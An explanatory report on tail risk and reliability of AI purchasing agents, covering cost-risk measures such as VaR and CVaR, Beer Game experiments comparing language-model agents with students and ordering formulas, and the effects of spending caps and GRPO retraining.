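# Tail Risk and Reliability Standards for AI Agents in Procurement and Production

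## Average cost, rare losses and the terms used to measure them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as placing an order or changing a price, over many steps and without anyone approving each one. Firms are starting to use agents for operational decisions, which are the recurring choices of what to buy, how much to make, what price to set and when to ship. An agent can cost less than people on average but still, on rare occasions, make a decision that loses more money than the agent has ever saved. Tail risk is the possibility of such a loss, named after the tail, or thin far end, of a graph of outcomes. Reliability is how dependably an agent does its job under stated conditions, which is different from its average performance.

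A food wholesaler is deciding whether to let an agent send purchase orders to suppliers without a buyer reviewing them first. Each morning the agent would read recent sales, current stock and pending deliveries, then choose a quantity for each product. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares four ways of dividing this job between a language model and a standard ordering formula. The formula calculates a target stock level from past data, subtracts the goods already in transit, and caps the result to keep orders from swinging too widely. It can run alone, or the model can replace it, supply its inputs, or see its recommendation and override it. In the overriding arrangement, the model's instructions state that the formula assumes steady demand, on-time delivery and no lost orders. If the model concludes that a shipment has been lost, it will order again, which prevents a shortage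 if it is right but buys the same goods twice if it is wrong.

### Two agents compared

A run is one complete execution of an agent on a task or simulation from start to finish. For the wholesaler it might be three months of ordering. Suppose agent A costs 100 in nine runs out of ten and 1,100 in the tenth, while agent B costs 220 every time. (B could just as well be the present buying team.)

Expected cost is the average cost over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. For A it is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,100 = 200, and for B it is 220, so A costs 20 less per run on average.

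The standard deviation measures how far runs typically fall from that average. It is the square root of the mean squared distance from the average. Nine of A's runs lie 100 below its mean and one lies 900 above, which gives a standard deviation of 300. Dividing this by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, 150% for A, which can be used to compare agents whose costs differ in scale. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports coefficients from 26% to 52% for three models playing a supply-chain simulation called the Beer Game. Both measures share a weakness, which is that they treat unusually low costs the same as unusually high ones. An agent that cost 300 in nine runs and earned the firm 700 in the tenth would have the same mean and standard deviation as A, but it would be less worrying because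 its rare outcome is a gain.

Tail measures describe only the worst outcomes. They are based on a quantile, the value that a stated share of outcomes does not exceed. Value at risk (VaR) is the quantile of cost that the firm exceeds in only a stated share of runs, such as the worst 5%. Formally, for a tail share α, VaR is the smallest cost c for which the probability of paying more than c is at most α. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost within that worst share of runs.

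| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 200 | 220 |
| Standard deviation | 300 | 0 |
| Coefficient of variation | 150% | 0% |
| VaR, worst 10% | 100 | 220 |
| VaR, worst 5% | 1,100 | 220 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1,100 | 220 |

The VaR rows look odd, but they are correct. Exactly 10% of A's runs cost more than 100, so 100 satisfies the definition at the 10% level and A appears safer than B. Raise A's failure rate from 10% to 10.1% and its VaR jumps to 1,100. CVaR has no such cliff, because it averages over everything in the tail:

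CVaR = VaR + (average excess over VaR) ÷ α

Runs at or below the VaR count as zero excess. For A at the 10% level, the result is 100 + (0.1 × 1,000) ÷ 0.1 = 1,100.

When the cutoff falls within a group of identical outcomes, CVaR includes only enough of the group to fill the tail. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using returns, where lower values are worse. A process returns 0 with probability 4%, 0.5 with probability 8%, and 1 otherwise. The worst 10% consists of all the zeros plus six of the eight percentage points at 0.5, and its average is 0.3.

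CVaR can also understate the risk of very rare failures. If A fails in one run out of a hundred, at the same cost of 1,100, the worst 10% of its runs contains one failure for every nine ordinary runs. The average cost of those runs is 200, below B's 220. Bourigault and colleagues prove more generally that if failures are rarer than the tail share and all other runs turn out equally well, CVaR rises and falls exactly with the mean and adds no information about which agent is safer. A firm worried about a one-in-a-thousand loss has to look at the worst thousandth of runs, which takes far more testing than looking at the worst tenth.

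A firm that could easily absorb a loss of 1,100 might sensibly choose A, so Long and colleagues seem to go too far in calling a policy with low average cost and occasional wildly volatile orders "practically unviable" as a general rule. How much extra average cost to accept for a thinner tail depends on the firm's finances as well as on the agent. However, the firm may not be able to pass the loss to its software supplier. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, standard AI contracts typically cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid, often a year's subscription, and exclude consequential damages such as lost production.

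### What counts as a tail event

A tail event is an outcome that exceeds a stated cost or severity threshold and occurs in only a small share of runs. People who write about AI agents use the term for total costs, single actions and broken rules, and a test that detects one of these can miss the others.

The two-agent example uses the sense of an extreme total cost, where the costs of the whole run are added up and compared with a threshold. A run can pass the threshold without any single step looking strange. In one of Foley & Lardner's hypothetical cases, an agent trying to free up working capital uses outdated supplier data and cuts the safety stock (the reserve kept for unexpected events). When demand arrives, the factory line stops and the firm pays for emergency freight. Someone reviewing the agent's orders one at a time might well have approved all of them.

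An order for fifty times the usual quantity is an example of an extreme single action. Long and colleagues plot outlier orders, meaning orders far outside the middle half of what the agent ordered in the same week of other runs. Such an order may be harmless if demand surges or the supplier agrees to cancel. It is easier to stop than a bad total, because a guardrail (a fixed rule outside the model that blocks or caps certain actions, such as a spending limit) can check it before it goes out. Foley & Lardner recommend limits on order value, volume and changes of route, beyond which the agent must refer the decision to a person.

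Some failures are acts that the firm forbids or cannot undo, whatever they cost, such as buying from a banned supplier or deleting the order history. Averaging these into a cost figure hides them, since a forbidden purchase may even save money. They also need not be rare. Long and colleagues found that two models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases.

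A tail-risk probability means little without a stated threshold, unit and population of cases. The unit may be a decision, a run or a year, and the choice changes the probability a great deal. Suppose an agent places 50 orders a day and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of being disastrous. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one disaster over a year of 18,250 orders is about 84%.

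The population is the set of situations over which the rate holds. A failure rate measured in ordinary weeks with familiar suppliers is a poor guide to the week before a holiday or the month after a port closes. Engineers use the term "operational envelope" for the stated conditions (inputs, tools, users, limits) within which a reliability claim applies. For the wholesaler, a usable statement might be "a total cost above 1,000, per three-month run, with the current suppliers and no product launches".

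### Where bad outcomes come from

Some bad runs result from outside events, such as customers no longer buying or a supplier going bankrupt, when any purchaser, human or machine, would have lost money. Others result from the agent's own randomness. A language model typically draws its output from a range of probable answers, so the same stock figures can lead to an order for 80 cases in one run and 120 in another.

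Long and colleagues separate these two with a standard identity, the law of total variance (variance is the square of the standard deviation). In words:

variance of orders = variance of the average order across demand patterns + average variance of orders within one demand pattern

Suppose demand is either high or low with equal probability, and the agent orders an average of 120 cases when demand is high and 80 when it is low. The variance due to demand is 20² = 400. If the agent's orders vary with a standard deviation of 15 at each level of demand, its own randomness adds 15² = 225, for a total variance of 625. An experimenter can measure the variance from the agent's randomness directly by replaying one demand pattern many times, which a working business cannot do.

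Systematic error appears in neither term. An agent that orders 50 cases too many in every run has no variance but wastes money every time. Long and colleagues identify two such errors in their agents, which overreact to backlogs and neglect goods already on order. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer can reduce random scatter, but it doesn't remove a mistake that most of the answers share. To find that mistake, the tester needs an outside standard, such as the formula's recommendation or the cost that a good human buyer achieves.

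A systematic error with a rare trigger can look like a random failure. Foley & Lardner imagine a company's agent that reads duplicated sales records as real demand and places excess orders. If the agent does this whenever duplicates appear, the failure looks rare in the company's records only because duplicates are rare, and a thousand test runs on clean data would never show it.

Whether a large firm can rely on averages also depends on whether its losses share a cause. Suppose a chain runs agent A separately in 1,000 stores. If bad runs strike the stores independently, about 100 stores will have one, the total cost will be around 200,000, and the chance of exceeding the 220,000 that B would cost is roughly 2%. If one cause, such as a corrupted data feed, affects every store at once, the total is 100,000 with 90% probability and 1,100,000 with 10% probability. Expected cost is 200,000 in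 both cases, but independence nearly eliminates the tail, while a shared cause makes the firm's loss from a bad run a thousand times that of a single store.

### How much ordering firms have delegated

Large-scale unsupervised ordering predates language-model agents. Amazon Science's *The evolution of Amazon's inventory planning system* describes mathematical models that forecast demand and determine how much to buy from each supplier, in a store with hundreds of millions of products. Amazon Science's *re:MARS revisited* records a talk on the system by two Amazon executives, titled "Hands-off-the-wheel automation".

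DoorDash, the delivery company, comes closest to the wholesaler's choice. PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026) reports that software from Atomic, a Boston startup, automates 90% of purchasing for DashMart, DoorDash's network of small warehouses for quick delivery. The software places daily orders across hundreds of locations, and employees handle the exceptions it flags. DoorDash has delegated real purchasing work to the software, but the 90% figure does not by itself show that a language model chooses the quantities. DashMart had also automated much of this work before. RELEX's *Scaling Beyond Manual Processes*, a vendor's account, dates the full rollout of an earlier forecasting and replenishment system to May 2023.

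In other cases, companies describe their use of agents more modestly than others do. Foley & Lardner state, without citing a source, that Walmart uses agentic AI for autonomous inventory replenishment and that agents manage about 40% of the freight forwarder Flexport's operations. Flexport (2026) announced agents for auditing customs filings, claiming tariff refunds and packing containers efficiently, none of which is purchasing. According to The Loadstar's *Flexport-Freightmate case tests ownership of AI freight data and workflows*, Flexport's chief executive has declared a "code red" to build agents faster, but stresses that its own staff still solve problems on the ground from more than 40 locations.

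Many of the agents that firms describe do not make the final decision. Microsoft reported in early 2026 that it had deployed more than 25 agents and applications in its own supply chains and aimed for over 100 by the end of the year. The three it describes simulate demand, forecast storage needs for spare parts, and recommend shipping routes. GrubMarket's agent drafts purchase orders for food distributors from supplier documents, and staff can review each draft before creating an order, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* (2026). Choco, a platform for food distributors, processes more than 8.8 million orders a year with the help of agents, according to OpenAI's *Choco automates food distribution with AI agents* (2026), but this is mainly order entry, because the customer has already decided what to buy.

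In July 2025, Walmart (2025) described agentic AI as a capability its engineers could layer onto existing systems as they found the time. A statement from the following year describes further progress, with agents that help anticipate demand and decide where inventory sits, and assistive tools "on a clear path toward greater autonomy". It gives no figure for orders that go out without review. Retail Brew reported cautious remarks about agentic operations from Walmart's chief executive, John Furner: "it's early, and there's a lot that we have to learn".

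## The Beer Game experiment: cheap on average, unstable from run to run

Researchers can use a simulation to put an agent through the same months of business many times. Several groups have done this with the Beer Game, a management exercise developed at MIT around 1960. Long and colleagues replaced its human players with AI agents. Some agents incurred much lower costs than student teams on average, but their costs varied widely between runs that started identically.

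### How the game works

Four firms form a supply chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, and each firm restocks from the next one up, except the factory, which brews its own. Each week, the player running each firm chooses only how much to order or brew. Players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees customer demand. In the instructions Long and colleagues gave their agents, an order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more to arrive. Holding a case costs 0.50 a week, and owing a case to a buyer costs 1.00. The goal is to minimize the four firms' total cost.

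Customers order 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) uses the usual starting position, in which each firm has 12 cases in stock and 4 more at every stage of the pipeline, so the chain begins in balance.

That single step in demand is enough to upset the chain. The retailer's stock falls, so it orders 12 cases. Nothing extra arrives for three weeks, the stock keeps falling, and the retailer increases its order again. The wholesaler, who knows only that the retailer's orders have tripled, runs short too and sends an even larger order up the chain. When the beer arrives, everyone has too much and stops ordering. Order swings grow as they move up the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. Human players make it worse because they don't fully count the beer they have ordered but not yet received, as John Sterman showed in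 a 1989 experiment described in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026).

### Thirty runs of each model

Long and colleagues had a separate copy of the same language model run each firm. Every week the agent received its stock level, backlog, newest incoming order, latest delivery and the cost rules, and it replied with the quantity to order. It had no information about the rest of the chain. The researchers ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model, using the same instructions and customer demand in every run.

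| Model | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Costliest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |

Qwen's most expensive run cost less than the average run of either of the other two models. Qwen has both the lowest average cost and the thinnest tail, so a firm choosing among these models would not face the trade-off between the two that it would face with the hypothetical agents A and B.

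But low variation does not always mean low cost. In a 20-week version of the game, GPT-4o mini had a coefficient of variation of only 13%, against 42% for GPT-5 mini, but its average cost was 7,093 against 2,142. The standard deviations were almost equal, at 891 and 906, so GPT-4o mini's coefficient was lower almost entirely because its average cost was more than three times as high. A firm that ranked the two models by coefficient of variation would have picked GPT-4o mini despite its consistently high costs.

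Costs rose much faster than the length of the game. GPT-5 mini's average cost rose from 2,142 over 20 weeks to 3,927 over 25, an 83% increase for a game that was 25% longer. For Llama the increase was 94%. Much of the cost comes late, after early orders have passed through the delays, so a short trial would have made both models look better than they are.

Thirty runs are enough to estimate an average, but they reveal little about rare failures. A disaster that occurs in one run in a hundred has a 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26% chance of appearing in 30 runs. If it cost 100,000, it would add 1,000 to the true average cost of a run, and most 30-run tests would leave this out of their estimate. Common tail measures are also unreliable, since the worst 5% of 30 runs is one and a half runs. It is better to read the maxima in the table as rough estimates of a one-in-thirty bad run than as the worst these agents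 can do.

### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns one run, in which the factory's orders swing more from week to week than the retailer's. Long and colleagues define a second effect that appears only when several runs are compared. Take one firm in one week, such as the distributor in week 15, and collect what it ordered in that week of every run. The variance of those numbers is the run-to-run variance. Agent bullwhip is the growth of this variance up the chain or over time, with customer demand held the same. Two ratios measure it:

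ratio up the chain = run-to-run variance of a firm's order ÷ run-to-run variance of its customer's order in the same week

ratio over time = run-to-run variance of a firm's order next week ÷ run-to-run variance of its order this week

A ratio above 1 means that the differences between runs grow from one stage of the supply chain to the next. If the standard deviation of orders across runs in some week is 1 case for the retailer, 2 for the wholesaler and 6 for the distributor, the variances are 1, 4 and 36, and the ratios are 4 and 9.

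Long and colleagues show the effect in plots of orders from Qwen-3 4B, the steadiest of the three models. In week 15 the retailer's orders hardly differ between runs, but the spread is wider at the wholesaler and widest at the distributor and the factory. The distributor's spread also grows over the weeks. An early difference of a case or two changes the firm's stock, backlog and later deliveries. Those figures go into the agent's next prompts, so the agent soon faces different problems in two runs that began identically.

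To explain the growth, Long and colleagues build a mathematical model in which every firm follows an order-up-to rule. The firm forecasts demand, multiplies the forecast to get a target, and orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way and minus any backlog, up to that target. Each firm's target also contains a random error, which stands for the agent's inconsistency. The law of total variance then splits the variance of a firm's orders into a demand part, passed up from customers, and a decision part, which comes from the errors. Both grow by at least a factor Γ at each step up the chain:

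Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand the target covers, and λ is the weight of the latest order in the forecast. If every firm's error has the same variance s², the decision part at the k-th firm is at least 2s²(1 + Γ + … + Γᵏ⁻¹).

If deliveries take two weeks and firms order weekly, θ is 3. Setting λ to 0.2 then gives a Γ of 2.6. With errors of one case (s = 1), the decision part is at least 2 at the retailer and 56 at the factory. The factory's orders would differ between runs by a standard deviation of about 7.5 cases even though customers bought the same amount each time. The model makes some unrealistic assumptions, such as allowing negative orders and treating errors as independent from week to week, so it is more useful for showing the mechanism than for predicting how much orders will vary.

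Ordinary ordering software that follows the same rule has the same Γ and amplifies changes in customer demand just as strongly. But it doesn't have the random error, so it places the same orders every time customer demand is the same.

The formula also suggests why Qwen might beat larger models, a result that seems at odds with Long and colleagues' conclusion that a model's capability matters most. Their earlier article for managers, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, notes that newer reasoning models often applied an order-up-to rule. An agent that keeps revising its forecast under such a rule has a high Γ, while one that roughly copies the order it has just received has a Γ near 1. Copying works well in a game where demand changes once and then stays constant. This explanation is only a guess, but if it is right, Qwen's advantage might not hold in a market with more complicated demand.

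In a further experiment, Long and colleagues held customer demand at 4 cases every week. Orders still varied between runs, slightly at the retailer and much more upstream. The 30 runs of the main experiment all had the same demand pattern, so their differences also came from the agents' decisions. The constant-demand test rules out the possibility that the instability is merely a confused reaction to the jump from 4 cases to 8, since the agents had only each other to react to.

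### Why majority votes failed

Long and colleagues tried using the model's most common answer out of 10 samples for each order, and then out of 100. This ought to help if the differences between runs come from random answers, but the runs still differed substantially and extreme orders still occurred.

Their explanation is that the extra samples repeat the model's systematic errors, which are overreacting to backlogs and neglecting beer already on the way. That seems right but incomplete. Errors shared by all the samples would make every run bad in the same way, so something else must cause the differences between runs.

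One possibility is that many of the votes are close. If a model facing a backlog answers 20 cases half the time and 60 the other half, each answer is still equally likely to win a vote of 100 samples. If it answers 20 six times out of ten, 20 wins about 98% of the time. Voting helps only when one answer is clearly more likely than the others. A policy that overreacts to backlogs will then turn a remaining difference of one or two cases into a big one a few weeks later.

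In the mathematical model, cutting the variance of every firm's error by nine tenths would also cut the decision part at the factory by nine tenths. The spread persisted, which suggests that voting did little to reduce the original errors. The comparison was with the Qwen-3 4B chain, and a model with firmer preferences might gain more from voting. Long and colleagues did have success with limiting the agents' spending and retraining the model.

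### The student benchmark

The claim that agents beat people rests on a comparison with 12 Georgia Tech cohorts, which had more than 100 undergraduates in total. The student teams spent an average of 3,207 over 20 weeks. GPT-5 mini spent 33% less than that average, and an untreated Qwen2.5 3B spent 77% less. These percentages look inconsistent when applied to the 25-week costs, and the 25-week runs also used a different Qwen model, Qwen-3 4B.

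Long and colleagues list the cost of every student team, so the spread can be compared too. The 11 teams in the 20-week average have a coefficient of variation of about 93%, roughly twice that of GPT-5 mini. The comparison is not quite fair, because the human figure reflects differences between groups of people, while the agents' figure reflects differences between repeated runs of one model. A firm that employs one experienced buyer does not face the variation found across a class of students.

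Four of the 11 student teams had costs between 4,733 and 8,785, which pulled the human average up to 3,207. The median team spent 1,735, and the other seven teams each spent less than GPT-5 mini's average of 2,142. GPT-5 mini's advantage came from avoiding results as bad as those of the worst teams, not from outperforming a typical team.

Long and colleagues also dropped two results as anomalies. One team spent 208,920 in 20 weeks. Another had spent 6,259 by week 20 and 79,879 by week 25. These are the most interesting results for a study of tail risk, though it is reasonable to omit them when describing ordinary performance, since the first alone would raise the human average to about 20,350. If the figures reflect real decisions rather than typing errors, the students had a far thicker tail than any of the three agents in the 25-week test, and the game allows much larger losses than any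 in the agents' 30 runs.

Only six student results remain for the 25-week game after the exclusion. Long and colleagues give their average cost as 6,739, but the listed costs average 6,239. Measured against the lower figure, GPT-5 mini saves about 2,300 in an average run, and its costliest run exceeds the human average by about 2,400. That run cancels the savings of roughly one average run, which is well short of a failure that costs more than the agent has ever saved. The experiment shows that such agents are unstable, but 30 runs are too few to establish whether they can also cause ruinous losses.

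### Agents against an ordering formula

A firm like the food wholesaler could also use a standard ordering formula instead of an agent, but the cost tables of Long and colleagues do not include one. Joo and colleagues make this comparison, using newer models. Their chain has an importer in place of the distributor and runs for 40 days. Customer demand varies randomly between 0 and 8 units a day, and the agents have this information. The prompts never mention the Beer Game, whereas Long and colleagues name it in the first line of theirs. Naming the game might help a model recall published advice about it.

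| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Compared with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to formula | 593 | |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +77% |
| Rule imitating human players | 1,284 | +116% |

All four agents did better than the imitation of human players but worse than a one-line formula, so beating students at the Beer Game is a low bar. The formula had an advantage because Joo and colleagues tuned its targets on 400 other sequences of the same kind of demand, and few real firms know their demand that well. They also set the models to low reasoning effort.

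Agents can read a written warning and a formula cannot, so Joo and colleagues tested whether a typhoon warning would give agents an advantage. The typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the import port for three days. A closure would hold up about 12 units, so the expected shortage was 6 units, and only the importer had reason to stock up. Adding half the expected shortage to the importer's target in a formula lowered costs by 7.8 per run on average. For the agents, the warning raised costs by 17 for Terra, 26 for Sol, 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet. The increases for Terra and Sol could be chance, but Opus and Sonnet had higher costs with the warning on all ten demand sequences.

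The Sol, Opus and Sonnet agents ordered too much at every firm, including the retailer and the wholesaler. Opus placed more than three times as many extra orders as a formula that stocked up by the full expected shortage. When Joo and colleagues made their formula stock up at the retailer and the wholesaler too, it drew goods away from the importer before the port closed, which made the importer's shortage worse. On average, the warning did not save the agents money, even in the runs where the port closed.

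Without a warning, the typhoon would have cost the formula's chain about 28 per run on these sequences, averaged over the cases with and without a closure. Sonnet's precautions cost six times that. This result suggests that a firm that wants its agent to watch for rare disasters should test the agent's response to warnings before relying on it. The error would not have shown up as instability from run to run, because Opus and Sonnet made it consistently.

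### Other Beer Game experiments

Joo and colleagues sampled each decision only once, so their results cannot separate the agents' randomness from differences in demand. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), a pilot study with four firms, 12 periods and a fire at the top supplier, is the closest to an independent check on agent bullwhip. Amar ran three games with a small model, GPT-6 Luna, then repeated them with the same demand and prompts. The variance of orders relative to customer demand changed little at the retailer, for example from 11.0 to 13.6 in the first game. At the supplier in that game, it rose about 17-fold, from 8.0 to 134.2.

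This matches the pattern that Long and colleagues describe, though the software and model are different. The evidence is still only three pairs of games, and the rules differ, since unfilled orders in Amar's game are lost instead of carried over. Amar warns that one set of games would have shown the fire multiplying the instability at the factory about sixfold, while the other showed almost no effect. Simple rules also did better in Amar's games, where the agents' chains scored below both scripted policies in five of six comparisons.

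Failed model calls were a more mundane source of bad runs in the pilot. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, and the software recorded each failure as an order of zero. Even after Amar fixed the settings, seven calls failed because the model used all 12,000 of its allowed tokens on hidden reasoning and gave no answer. Long and colleagues seem to have had a similar problem, since their article for managers describes the rule-breaking by Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 as answers in the wrong format. Researchers can correct for such failures afterward, but a live business whose software treats a missing answer as zero receives no goods.

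There is also evidence that agents place extreme orders less often than people. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran 32 games of 20 periods for each arrangement of DeepSeek and GPT models. Orders became 74% to 82% more variable up the chain, but the variance was far below that of human players in earlier experiments. It averaged 39 for chains run entirely by DeepSeek-V3, against 8,434 for one group of human teams. The medians were 19 and 20, so a typical agent chain was about as erratic as a typical human team, and nearly all of the difference in the averages came from a few people who placed enormous orders. The two results that Long and colleagues discarded look like the same phenomenon. The finding weakens any assumption that replacing people with agents makes the tail thicker, but it does not contradict agent bullwhip, because Jiang and colleagues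 measured variance within a game and not between identical runs.

In June 2026 Happily.ai, which sells a product for improving coordination within firms, reported the opposite result on cost in a web page titled *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*. Its four AI teams ran up 2.6 times the costs of two human teams over 32 weeks, and one AI factory ordered 80 cases in a week when customers wanted 8. The company acknowledges that it held only one session, that the agents ran on a small, fast model with a simple prompt, and that some of the human players had played before.

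Whether an agent beats humans at the Beer Game depends heavily on the human players, who probably account for more of the clash with Long and colleagues than the agents do. Happily.ai charged twice as much for stock and backlogs, so halving its figures puts the two games on roughly the same scale, assuming similar delays and starting stocks. On that scale, its agents cost about 2,355 over 32 weeks, less than GPT-5 mini's 3,927 over 25. But its human teams cost only about 907, roughly half of what the median Georgia Tech team spent in just 20 weeks. Passing each order up the chain unchanged would have cost about 736.

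An earlier, more dramatic result deserves less weight. Dhar (2025), in *The Collaboration Paradox*, simulated a chain of three firms over 150 days and reported that agents designed to cooperate did worse than a fixed ordering rule, often meeting less than 5% of customer demand. The manufacturer hoarded stock while the retailer ran out. Dhar traces this to a flaw in the programmed logic, which stored every delivery at the manufacturer and had no step for sending goods on. A more capable model could not have sent the stock on either. In the later experiment on choosing strategies, ordinary code also replaced the language model's written output. Even the fixed rule met only about 11% of demand, which suggests that the simulation was poorly set up.

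## The Beer Game remedies: spending limits and retraining

After majority voting failed, Long and colleagues tried two stronger remedies for their agents' instability. A spending cap blocks extreme orders without changing the model, so it works with any model. Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so a firm needs access to them. Both remedies made Qwen-3 4B's costs in the game much lower and steadier, although it was already the steadiest of the three models in the 25-week test.

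### The spending cap

Each agent gets a fixed budget for the whole game and cannot order more than the remaining budget allows. Long and colleagues set the budget at twice total customer demand. Customers want 184 cases over 25 weeks, so if one unit of budget buys one case, each firm can order at most 368 cases, an average of about 15 a week.

The spending cap is meant to stop panic ordering, in which an agent that has run out of stock orders far more than it needs. One firm's order is the next firm's demand, so if the wholesaler orders 100 cases instead of 10, the distributor runs out too, and its agent sees what looks like a tenfold rise in demand. Each firm could otherwise order more in total than the firm it supplies, but the cap gives all four firms the same ceiling. The factory can therefore never brew more than twice what customers buy, whatever the other agents order.

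For Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game, the cap cut the average cost by 22%, the coefficient of variation from 26% to 12%, and the cost of the worst of 30 runs by 45%. By these percentages, the average run with the cap cost about 1,236 and the worst about 1,566, which is slightly less than the average run without the cap.

Elsewhere in the paper, Long and colleagues report a saving of only 3% for the same model. The difference probably comes from the game set-ups. The 3% matches the 20-week game, in which the cap lowered the average cost from 728 to 708, while the 22% comes from the 25-week game. The 20-week results also list the model as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so the two percentages may describe different models. In either case, a chain with an average cost of only 728 has little over-ordering for a cap to prevent.

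The spending cap reduced costs more in chains that over-ordered more. In the 20-week game, it lowered costs by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 25% for GPT-5 mini. Llama's coefficient of variation also fell, from 46% to 37%. But a cap only limits the losses from a poor ordering policy and does not improve the policy, so GPT-4o mini's costs were still 4,351, well above the student average of 3,207.

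In their article for managers, Long and colleagues compare the budget to a brake that acts when an agent tries to place a massive order. This probably explains only part of the budget's effect. An agent that has ordered exactly what customers bought still has about 300 cases of budget left after week 10 and could use it all on one order. The prompt also has a slot for budget information, so the agents probably knew their limit and may have ordered more carefully as a result. The researchers calculated the budget from the game's true demand, so it also gave the agents a hint about how much beer customers would eventually want.

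### When a cap fails

A real firm has to set its cap from a forecast. Suppose it expects the usual 184 cases and sets the cap at 368, but from week 5 customers want 24 cases a week instead of 8, which raises total demand to 520. An agent that correctly matches demand runs out of budget in week 19 and cannot order anything for the last six weeks. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a tight cap may block the right response to a real shock, but they tested their cap only on demand they knew in advance.

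Updating the cap as demand changes is difficult because the factory sees only the distributor's orders. A cap based on recent orders would loosen just when panic orders arrived. Only the retailer's sales figures are free of this distortion, so the other firms would need access to them. Sharing those figures helps even without a cap. When Long and colleagues gave every agent the current week's customer demand, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick.

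Long and colleagues also suggest capping the size of each order, or stopping new orders once stock passes a threshold. A stock threshold adapts better to a real surge in demand, because the surge lowers stock and so allows more orders. But the threshold would have to count goods already on the way, since a panic-buying agent typically has no stock and a large delivery coming.

A cap on total spending also does not prevent badly timed orders. In Amar's simulation, a typical retailer agent running on GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in five of 12 periods and between 12 and 24 units in each of the others. None of these orders is extreme, and the chains met at least 94% of customer demand, so the total ordered was probably close to demand. A budget of twice demand would probably not have blocked any of these orders. Yet the variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand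 across the three models Amar tested.

### Retraining with GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. Many such methods need a second model to predict the future cost of each situation. Long and colleagues chose GRPO because it doesn't need these predictions, which would be unreliable because each agent sees only its own part of the chain and an order takes weeks to take effect.

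At each training step, the current model plays a group of complete games, filling all four positions. Customer demand is random, with an average of 5 to 20 cases a week in some games and 8 to 20 in others.

Each order then gets a score equal to the negative of the holding and backlog costs the firm pays from that week until the end of the game. The score for an order in week 10 leaves out the costs of weeks 1 to 9, which the order could not have changed.

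The program compares each score with the scores for the same firm and week in the other games of the group. The result is the order's advantage:

advantage = (r − r̄) ÷ (s + ε)

Here r is the order's score, r̄ is the group's average score for that firm and week, and s is the standard deviation of those scores. Subtracting r̄ shows whether the order did better or worse than average. Dividing by s puts all weeks on the same scale, so that early orders do not dominate just because more weeks of cost follow them. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when all scores are equal.

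Suppose that in a group of four games, the distributor's costs from week 10 onward are 200, 250, 300 and 650. The average is 350 and the standard deviation is 177, so the advantages of its week-10 orders are 0.85, 0.57, 0.28 and −1.70.

Finally, the program changes the weights to make orders with positive advantages more likely and orders with negative advantages less likely. A penalty discourages large departures from the original model. Each update uses the orders of all four firms to train one shared model. After many updates, each firm gets its own copy, which still receives data only on that firm's stock, backlog, orders and deliveries.

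It is unclear whether the games in a group have the same average demand. Long and colleagues say that these games share the same environment, but also that each game draws a new average demand. If demand differs within a group, part of each advantage reflects how hard the game was rather than how good the order was, which would slow learning.

### Results of retraining

Long and colleagues tested the retrained model on the standard game. The cap figures in this table come from applying the reported percentages to the untreated results.

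| Qwen-3 4B, 30 runs of 25 weeks | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Costliest run | Costliest ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 | 1.80 |
| Spending cap | about 1,236 | 12% | about 1,566 | about 1.27 |
| Retrained | 952 | 13% | 1,353 | 1.42 |

Retraining gave the lowest average cost and the lowest worst-run cost. The ratio in the last column helps separate the effect of a lower average from that of a shorter tail. If retraining had only made every run 40% cheaper, the ratio would have stayed at 1.80 and the worst run would have cost about 1,710 instead of 1,353. By this calculation, about three quarters of the fall in the worst cost came from the lower average and one quarter from a shorter tail. For the cap, the split is about half and half.

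The untreated model's worst run was 3.1 standard deviations above its average, and the retrained model's was 3.2. Retraining seems to have shrunk the whole distribution of costs without removing the occasional run that is far worse than the rest. With the cap, the worst run was about 2.2 standard deviations above average, roughly what would be expected from 30 draws from a bell curve. Each of these numbers depends on a single run, so they are only suggestive, but they are consistent with the fact that the cap acts on runs with extreme orders while retraining changes every order.

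The retrained agents never placed an order of 100 cases or more, even without a cap. That is a high threshold, though, because customers in the game never buy more than 8. Adding the cap improved the retrained model only a little further, and Long and colleagues conclude that a firm doesn't need both.

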